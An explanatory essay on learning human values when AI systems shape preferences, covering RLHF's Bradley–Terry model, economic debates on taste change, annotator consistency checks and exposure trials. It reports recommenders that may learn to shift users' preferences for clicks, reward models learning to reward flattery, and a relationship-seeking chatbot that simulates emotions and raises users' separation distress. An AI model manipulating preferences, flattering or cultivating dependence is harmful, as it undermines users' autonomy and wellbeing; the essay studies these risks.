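# Learning people's values when the system shapes their preferences

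## What value learning assumes about preferences

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings, demonstrations or instructions, so that an AI system can act on it. Music services, news feeds and chatbots all use some version of it. Designers use it because people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly, and a machine that pursues an incomplete description can do a lot of harm.

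Value learning methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed and infer them from noisy data. This assumption is harmless for many purposes, but it becomes doubtful when the system also supplies the experiences that form those preferences. Someone who has used a music service for a year has heard mostly what the service selected for her, so her clicks reflect those selections as well as her own taste. A preference that depends in this way on the environment or system in which a person expresses it is called an endogenous preference. Anyone who wants to learn such preferences has to measure whether the system changed the person, and then judge which of her preferences, old or new, the system should serve.

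### Choices, comparisons and written objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or action is, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a high total. People make mistakes, so the inverse model must allow for them. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a lost chess game, where a machine that assumed the loser reasoned perfectly might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common way to allow for error is Boltzmann rationality, a rule under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random,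 and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, starts from paired comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such marks the developers train a reward model, a learned reward function, and then they train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly on it. The link between marks and scores is typically the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

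P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives it about 90%. With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule reduces to this formula. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap matters, so a score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every response leaves the probabilities unchanged.

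The remaining source is an objective that a designer writes down directly. Social media companies have typically told their systems to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the system shows. The system must still learn what each user will click on, but nobody asks the users whether clicking is what they care about. Such an objective is a proxy reward: it stands in for a goal the designer has and did not fully write out. (One can also treat the written function as mere evidence of that goal, which is the idea behind inverse reward design.)

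### What the formula leaves out

According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that each option has a single score, and that preferences depend only on the difference between two options' scores. It also assumes that comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who the annotator is. The textbook notes that these assumptions often fail in practice.

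In *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), as in most work of this kind, the reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It has no input for time, how the options appeared on the screen, or what the person had seen before. Suppose an annotator firmly prefers B in January and firmly prefers A in June, and the developers pool equal numbers of answers from both months. The best-fitting gap between the rewards for A and B is zero, the same as for an annotator who never cared either way.

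Defenders of the model can reply that it was never meant as a theory of the mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning, calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and says that using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that human values are scalar. That is a fair reply, and it suggests a practical fix: collecting new comparisons often. How quickly the approximation becomes inaccurate is an empirical question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked the same participants' answers over time and tested models on queries that came after the training data. For one group of participants, the models' performance got worse over time in three out of four settings. New data would correct the predictions, but it would not show developers why the answers had changed, which they would need to know to choose the right response.

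### One listener, one music service

When a service recommends music to a listener, Ruth, the recommendation can change her evaluation of that music in at least three ways.

On Monday the home screen lists an ambient album first, and Ruth plays it. She would have played something else if the service had listed it fifth, and on Tuesday, when the order is different, she does. This is a presentation effect, in which the way options appear changes Ruth's choice without changing her lastingly. The service can correct for it when measuring her preferences by shuffling the order, or asking the same question in two ways, and subtracting any differences caused by the presentation.

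Ruth has also never heard Ethiopian jazz, and from the description she expects to dislike it. The service plays her six tracks and she loves them. This is preference discovery, in which a person learns through experience how much she likes something. Shuffling the positions on the screen would not have helped, because she would have rated the genre low in every position. It helps to let her sample the music before asking her to rate it, and to give that rating more weight than her earlier guess.

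Suppose that Ruth used to love long symphonies and also knew plenty of three-minute singles. After a year of autoplay that favours short, loud tracks, she finds symphonies tedious, though she has learned nothing new about either kind of music. This lasting shift in what she wants is preference change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a similar case, as an illustration without measurements, in which a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more fast, high-stimulation content and may shorten attention spans over time. Cleaner questions and longer samples don't solve this problem, because Ruth's old and new ratings both accurately report what she wanted when she gave them. Someone has to estimate how her taste would have developed without the service, which is called the no-system baseline. More data can improve that estimate, but someone still has to decide which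 of her preferences to serve.

A wrong diagnosis does harm in either case. If the service has changed Ruth's taste but treats the new preference as one she had all along, it will count its own influence as success in learning what she likes. If she has simply discovered that she likes Ethiopian jazz but the service treats this as a change it caused, it will withhold the music to protect her.

Manipulation can work through more than one of the channels on this list, so it is not a fourth item. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give each person a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They let the reward function vary with this state, which supplies the index that Bradley–Terry lacks. The service could falsely tell Ruth that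 all her friends love an album. It could push melancholy playlists at midnight, when she is low and likely to keep listening, or it could cultivate a craving. Only the craving is a change of taste, so the service could manipulate Ruth without changing her tastes. A change in her tastes would not prove manipulation either, because good music teachers also change people's tastes.

### Do tastes change at all?

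Economists debated whether tastes change long before recommender systems existed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar from person to person, and that apparent changes in taste are really changes in prices, incomes, skill or knowledge. They disputed Alfred Marshall's explanation of musical taste. Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want, and attributed this to a change in their character or tastes.

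In Stigler and Becker's alternative, people combine goods such as records and concert tickets with time and skill to produce the things they get utility from, one of which is music appreciation, M. How much M an hour of listening yields depends on a stock of "music capital", S, which grows with education and past music appreciation. The utility function U(M, Z), where Z is everything else, stays fixed. As S grows, a unit of appreciation takes less listening time, so the person consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each use lowers the later capacity for euphoria and more heroin is then needed to produce the same amount. If demand for euphoria is inelastic enough, heroin use rises while euphoria declines. The account also covers advertising, which adds to a household's knowledge of a product, "whether real or fancied", and so leads the household to believe it gets more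 from each purchase.

An essay in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker define taste change out of existence by classifying everything people ordinarily call a change of taste as consumption capital. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by the explanations it yields. Some of these go beyond relabelling. For instance, they argue that a tax on an addictive good will cut consumption a lot if the addiction is beneficial, as with music, and rather little if it is harmful. But a theorist who may posit a new stock of capital for each new behaviour has a great deal of freedom, and Becker (1996) later used more of that freedom in *Accounting for Tastes*, positing one stock for a person's past experiences and another for social influences.

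Even so, the position remains tenable. Much of what looks like changing taste in music is accumulated skill or discovery. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the consumption of culture, discusses consumption capital alongside a rival account called learning by consuming. It cites an Italian survey in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians stick to popular music. Skill would explain that difference, but so would people with wide tastes being more likely to take up an instrument. Even Ruth's response to symphonies could be explained by skill, since she may have become worse at following a slow movement through lack of practice.

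Even if Stigler and Becker are right that a person's utility function is fixed, her choices still depend on what she has heard before, and a reward model that takes only the song as input leaves that out. Stable tastes also don't protect her from manipulation, because on their account imagined knowledge raises demand just as real knowledge does.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets and other economic institutions influence the evolution of values, tastes and personalities, and that economists had followed Thomas Hobbes in treating people as if they sprang up fully grown. An economist who assumes fixed preferences can neither accurately predict nor coherently evaluate the effects of a policy that changes them. Bowles thought that people acquire most preferences the way they acquire an accent, through exposure, imitation and the tasks they perform all day. He cites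 an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed subjects' attitudes on matters that nobody had mentioned to them, including how to organise a work group. He acknowledged that the evidence for most of the effects he described would not convince a confirmed sceptic.

Bowles also offers a test. An institution can change behaviour by changing incentives alone, but if it has changed preferences, those preferences should also explain what people do in other settings. (He defines preferences broadly, to include how a person construes a situation.) In Ruth's case, one would look at what she plays at a friend's house, on a different service with a neutral layout. The test detects presentation effects well, because they disappear when she leaves the original home screen. It can't separate preference change from discovery or acquired skill, because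 all three would also affect what she plays elsewhere, and this is where Stigler and Becker's view is hardest to refute.

### The feedback loop

A music service does something that most institutions do not: it measures each person's response and adjusts what that person meets next. The cycle runs like this:

1. The service shows Ruth a selection.
2. Ruth reacts by playing, skipping or rating.
3. The service records the reaction and updates its estimate of r.
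4. It uses the new estimate to choose the next selection, and the cycle starts again.

In an example with invented numbers, Ruth is indifferent between ambient and folk, so the true gap is zero. The service happens to list ambient first every time, and its position alone leads her to pick it 60% of the time. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of ambient, so the service plays her more ambient. She grows used to it, and some months later she picks it 70% of the time even when the order is random. The gap is now about 0.85 and reflects a real preference. The retrained model predicts Ruth better than the old one did, so the service's accuracy figures improve even though her preference began with the order of the list.

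*The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) points out that it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned something about its users, whether the users have changed or learned something, or whether the system has taught them to behave in a way that suits its objective. After a few rounds, the log of clicks no longer shows which of these happened.

Nobody was aiming for the result in Ruth's case. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), made the stronger claim that systems trained to maximise click-through will learn to produce such results. He argued that the way to get more clicks is to change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

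The reasoning about optimisers is sound, but the mechanism depends on three conditions holding together. Some content must shift tastes in a direction the system can learn. Training must credit the system's recommendations for clicks they lead to much later; accordingly, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tie the direct incentive to training over long horizons. And the gain from shifting Ruth's tastes must exceed what the system would earn by playing her what she already likes. Russell offers no measurements of users before and after, and the political events he names have many other possible causes. His passage is best read as an account of what such training would reward, which leaves open how much of it has happened.

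Russell restated the worry more generally in his 2022 essay, warning that a machine might gradually change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Making people easier to satisfy is different from making them more predictable, since a listener who reliably skips everything is predictable but not satisfied. He also saw why one cannot simply forbid machines to influence what people want. Newborns have nothing like the preferences of adults, and everyone develops adult preferences through experiences that other people largely chose.

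## Checking whether the way a question is asked produces the answer

Before fitting a reward model to Ruth's clicks or an annotator's marks, a developer should ask about the same preference in two ways that ought to get the same answer, and compare the results. Psychologists have run versions of this check for more than fifty years and found that people's answers change with the wording or format of the question, in patterns too regular to be explained by carelessness.

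### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one.

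If one underlying value produced both answers, students should have asked more for whichever bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) later asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed.

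Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The difference between the two possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with how many people chose the safe bet, and had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, and −0.03 with choices.

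These bets were imaginary, but the reversal also occurred when people played for real money and so had more reason to be careful. In a third experiment, 14 students played for cash, made each choice three times and heard their earlier answers before the last one. After choosing the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic then set up a game with a professional dealer in a Las Vegas casino, and 44 people completed it using their own money. The players chose the safe bet over an attractive long shot 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. The pattern was mirrored for bets on which players could expect to lose. This rules out the explanation that people name high prices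 because they enjoy playing, since that habit would have worked against the reversal with losing bets.

One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He also bid for each bet three times, offering 400 points every time for the safe one and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. A reward model fitted to his choices would rank the safe bet higher, while one fitted to his bids would rank the long shot higher. Repeating either question would not reveal this conflict, because his answers to each one consistently favored the same bet. Revealing it requires changing the form of the answer, in this case from a choice to a bid.

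### Anchors and displayed ratings

An irrelevant number can influence people's answers to a question. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Almost all of them still offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one, so their prices looked sensible relative to one another even though an arbitrary number had set the general level. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker anchoring in similar experiments, so the size of the effect is in doubt.

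Paired comparisons give some protection against anchoring, because an anchor that raises both options equally cancels out. But recommender systems often show a predicted rating for each item, which acts as a separate anchor. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003), users of the film site MovieLens re-rated films they had rated before. The site showed them predictions, some of which the researchers had set above or below the user's earlier rating, and the new ratings moved towards the number shown.

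In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them, so forgetting, which might explain the film ratings, could not explain these. Viewers who had been shown a falsely high system rating beforehand still gave higher ratings, and those shown a falsely low one gave lower ratings. The effect weakened when viewers had reason to think the system unreliable. In a further experiment, it grew roughly in proportion to how far the system rating had been distorted. The ratings alone don't show whether the viewers enjoyed the programme more or only reported that they did.

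A service that displays its predictions and then trains on the resulting ratings will overestimate its own accuracy. It can measure the overestimate by hiding the prediction from a random share of users and comparing their ratings with everyone else's.

### Repeating and rewording the question for annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbot developers have spent years improving how they combine annotators' answers but have seldom asked whether those answers are preferences at all. They place answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give because someone asked, without having any view. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are judgements the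 annotator puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and they carry some signal. Genuine preferences, at the other end, hold up under rewording and over time. They also set aside measurement artefacts, in which the annotator misread the task.

Their diagnostics all compare answers by the same person. For an annotator a, temporal consistency is the share of repeated items that receive the same answer:

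Temp(a) = (number of repeated items answered the same way) / (number of repeated items)

When a binary question is repeated exactly, guessing would give a consistency near 0.5. On a 100-point scale, two answers count as the same if they are within a set distance, such as 15 points. Framing consistency compares answers to a question and a rewording of it, and order consistency compares answers to the same pair presented in both orders. Another measure compares answers to different items that relate to the same value.

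Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated identical responses from the same model at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a routine exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The classification depended partly on whether they thought a person could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every greeting as a non-attitude. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the cases can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is.

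In the rewording test, annotators rated three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24.2% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one annotator rated one version 100 and the other 0. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher did not. Still, the results suggest that wording matters most for technical content that annotators are least equipped to assess.

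They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This figure uses a different measure of consistency, which involves no repeated questions. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the ratings given to different prompts within the theme by the variance expected from a random set of that annotator's ratings. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt 100 will look consistent on this measure, while one who gives a mild prompt 30 and a severe one 95 will look inconsistent, though she may only be drawing finer distinctions.

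They then split the annotators at the median, drew panels of five and compared majority labels. They report in an appendix that 17 labels flipped when they used only the more consistent half and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%, but that total would not be the effect of filtering out the inconsistent annotators.

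The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so keeping only those annotators makes the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. We would also expect this difference if the measure favours people who rate nearly everything in a harmful theme near the top of the scale. The result shows that the choice of annotators changes the labels. Whether the filtered labels train a better reward model is an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

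The practical advice doesn't depend on that figure. Repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, adds about 5–10% to the cost. For example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a usable individual score. Adding reworded versions of 10–15% of the items brings the total extra cost to an estimated 15–25% and helps show whether an item's wording is driving the answers. Full retests after one or two weeks, together with interviews about how annotators interpret the criteria, add at least 50% to the cost of the original data.

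The interviews are there because consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently while answering different questions. Repeating a question too soon tests memory, but if the retest comes months later, a changed answer may reflect a changed preference, and treating it as noise would discard evidence the developer needed.

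### The state of the person answering

All the checks so far vary the question, but the answer may also depend on the condition of the person giving it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. Swapping the order of two responses within a session would not reveal this, because the annotator is under the same strain both times.

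Collecting more labels might not help. Suppose annotators give 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the reassuring response by 15 percentage points. The overall rate then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, for example from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions doesn't change that shift. Shared working conditions also make annotators' errors correlated. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the estimate less precise without changing the size of the bias.

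Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all of these values for illustration. The evidence they cite for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they present no data from raters. The most direct of their five predictions is that a preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to such content. Testing it requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold. For outsiders, they offer a plan for a pilot study on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. The pilot would present 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure features such as how early a reassuring sentence appears in the response. It would test whether these measurements are reliable and detect differences between kinds of prompt. They acknowledge that it couldn't show that the raters' state caused any pattern it found.

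A rater's state of mind is a plausible source of bias, and a tool for measuring it is still being designed. A company that employs annotators could learn more at little cost by recording how long each person has been working and what they have just read, and by showing them the same items early and late in a session.

### Training people to answer as the model assumes

When people's answers don't match a preference model, researchers usually try to improve the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people answer. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving.

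Suppose one path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, and another heads straight for the destination. Under the partial return model, people should choose the coin path because they prefer whichever path earns more points within the clip. Under the regret model, they should choose the direct path because they prefer the one whose moves fall least short of the best available. If the annotator is thinking about regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will overestimate how much she cares about coins.

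Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared several ways of steering people towards one model or the other, each against a control group:

| What they changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the computed number beside each path | 39–43 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people the rule, then tested them in the same game | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
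| Taught people the rule, then tested them in a new game | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | No shift |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shift (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people consider where each path would leave the vehicle didn't significantly move answers in the intended direction, but did move them significantly towards regret. Rewording a question to remove one bias can evidently introduce another.

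The researchers wanted to change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. This distinction is clear in their game because they had taught everyone the scoring rules beforehand, so they could compare the reward function the algorithm recovered with the true one. In most conditions, the steered answers led to better recovery. In one exception, people who learned the partial return rule and applied it in the same game conformed to the model much more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. A model can therefore fit people's answers better while the developer learns less about what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this result to a limit on what partial return data can reveal about a reward function.

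Outside such a game, nobody has the true scoring rules. Suppose a music service trains Ruth to judge playlists by how much she enjoys the next five minutes. Her answers will become more consistent and the service's model will fit them better, but if she also cares about discovering composers, the service has taught her to leave that out. The training clarifies her preference if it only clears up what the question means, such as whether she is rating this track or the whole evening, and the service uses her answer only as a rating of that. It imposes a preference if it tells her which considerations count and the service treats the result as her overall judgement.

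To look for the difference, the service can ask a randomly chosen group the untrained question and check whether the trained answers predict what people play when nobody is instructing them. It can also show Ruth the two answers side by side and ask which one she stands by. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting data under more than one preference model. An algorithm can learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. Collecting both kinds of data seems safer than training everyone to leave out the same information.

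### Swapping the order, and what remains

Order is the easiest presentation effect to measure, because it can be reversed without altering either option. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B, and a coin toss decides which one comes first. They choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The calculation uses log-odds, the scale on which Bradley–Terry rewards are measured:

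- A shown first: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847
- A shown second: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405
- Order-free gap: (0.847 − 0.405) / 2 = 0.221
- Order effect: (0.847 + 0.405) / 2 = 0.626

Converting the order-free gap back into a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.221)), or 55.5%. If A had always come first, the reward model would have learned a gap of 0.847, nearly four times the order-free gap. If A had always come second, the model would have ranked B higher. The order effect, meaning the bonus for coming first or the equal penalty for coming second, is almost three times as large as the preference it obscures.

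Determining even the direction of that preference takes a fair amount of data. With 100 independent answers in each order, the 95% interval for the order-free figure is about 48% to 63%, so B might still be the favourite. The calculation also assumes that coming first helps A and B equally on the log-odds scale.

Two different kinds of group could produce these percentages. In one, everyone leans slightly towards A and is swayed by position. In the other, 40% always choose A, 30% always choose B, and 30% have no view and pick whichever comes first. In the second group, A's share among people with a preference is 40 / 70, or 57%, and the 55.5% figure does not describe any individual's preference. To tell the two groups apart, the developer has to show the same people both orders, with other items in between.

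Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove an influence that is part of a response. Suppose response A includes a compliment to the annotator that adds 0.5 to A's log-odds whether A is shown first or second. The compliment then adds 0.5 to both lines of the calculation, and so to their mean. Without it, the gap would be 0.221 − 0.5 = −0.279, and annotators would choose A only 43% of the time. This is one way a reward model can learn to reward flattery. The developer can measure the compliment's effect by rerunning the comparison with a version of A that leaves it out. This works less well when the influential part is an argument or news, because removing it may also remove a good reason for preferring A.

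The effect of exposure is even harder to remove. Once Ruth has grown used to ambient music, she picks it equally often in either position, and she would probably give the same answer next week. Her label passes every test for presentation effects, but the service's earlier selections may have produced her taste for ambient music.

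## Measuring whether exposure changes what people want

If Ruth chose what to play, a rise in her rating of ambient music after she listened to it may not mean that a service's selections gave her the taste. She may already have liked ambient music more than her first rating suggested. Psychologists overlooked this problem for half a century in experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more.

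### How choosing can look like changing

In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating went up and the rejected one's went down. Psychologists call this design the free-choice paradigm, and the idea that choice alters preferences was widely accepted for decades (Sharot, 2010). The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected and so come to like it less. Researchers measured the effect as a "spread", the chosen item's rise plus the rejected item's fall.

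*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that ratings of chosen and rejected items would spread apart after a choice even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose Ruth rates two albums 7 out of 10. Her true liking is 6.5 for album A and 7.5 for album B, but her noisy ratings missed the difference. When she has to choose, she picks B 80% of the time. She then rates both again, and the new ratings average 6.5 for A and 7.5 for B. If she picked B, the chosen album has gained 0.5 and the rejected one has lost 0.5, a spread of 1. If she picked A, the same ratings give a spread of −1. The average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, although her tastes never changed.

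Chen and Risen found the same error in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, who offered four-year-olds a choice between two of three items, A, B and C, that each child had rated equally. Children who had picked A over B then chose between B and C, and only 37% took B. The experimenters compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But children with fixed tastes would also take B only about a third of the time, because three of the six possible rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only ABC also puts B above C.

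Adding a control group that rated the items twice without choosing did not solve the problem, because researchers typically dropped the choosers who had picked the item they first rated lower, about 25% of them, but kept everyone in the control group. Chen and Risen instead had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Some students chose between the two rankings and others chose after the second one. The two prints moved apart in the rankings even among students who had not yet chosen, so choosing could not have caused that spread. Any real effect of choosing would have to appear as additional spread among the students who chose between the rankings.

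Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the free-choice experiment with preferences that never changed. The simulation still produced a spread, which was larger for hard choices than for easy ones, a pattern researchers had counted as evidence for dissonance.

The critique has its own weaknesses. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's general theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered and the example of Ruth's two albums doesn't depend on it. They also point out that a spread appears in blind-choice experiments, in which people don't know what they are picking, so their choices reveal nothing about their tastes. Johansson (2013) misled people about which option they had picked, a technique called choice blindness,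 and found that choices can affect later preferences. The title of another response to the critique, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), fairly sums up the evidence. Choosing probably changes what people like, but the older experiments can't show by how much.

A recommender's log has the same structure as Brehm's experiment, with a rating, then a choice, then another rating. Measuring the effect of exposure requires someone other than the listener to choose what she hears, and the simplest fair way to choose is at random.

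### Designing a trial of exposure

The music service could first ask a group of listeners how much they like ambient music, then randomly give some of them mostly ambient selections and the rest the usual mix. Suppose the average rating then rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 in the ambient group and from 40 to 47 in the other group. The estimated effect of the extra exposure is (55 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 8 points. The remaining 7 points come from things that affected everyone, such as the time of year or having answered the question before.

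Adding a group that hears ambient music only once would show whether the effect requires repetition or comes from a first impression. The service should also ask everyone again some weeks after the special selections stop, to distinguish a lasting change in taste from a passing mood or a fresh memory.

The service also needs to ask separately what Ruth believes ambient music is like, how much she enjoys it and whether she wants to hear more, because each can change without the others. If her beliefs have changed, she may just have learned something about the music. Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it, because people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. A service that learns from how often Ruth returns is mostly measuring wanting, and her ratings would be a closer measure of liking.

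### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with most of these features, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with them. The most relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions, claimed lived experiences and showed personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

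To control how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, the researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that they could add or subtract in any amount. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, at five strengths from λ = −1 to λ = +1, where λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Steering took more work than a written instruction to be friendly, but participants can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, instructed models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than 0.25.

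Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

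Wanting followed a different pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Over the same weeks, participants came to feel less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it, and this decline was also faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be a reaction to losing that access or to the end of a paid study. It is hard to know how much sadness would have built up if the conversations had continued.

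Reporting sadness takes little effort, so the researchers added a test that took some of the participants' time. They told people that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once for the same pay. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. But goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. Of those, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

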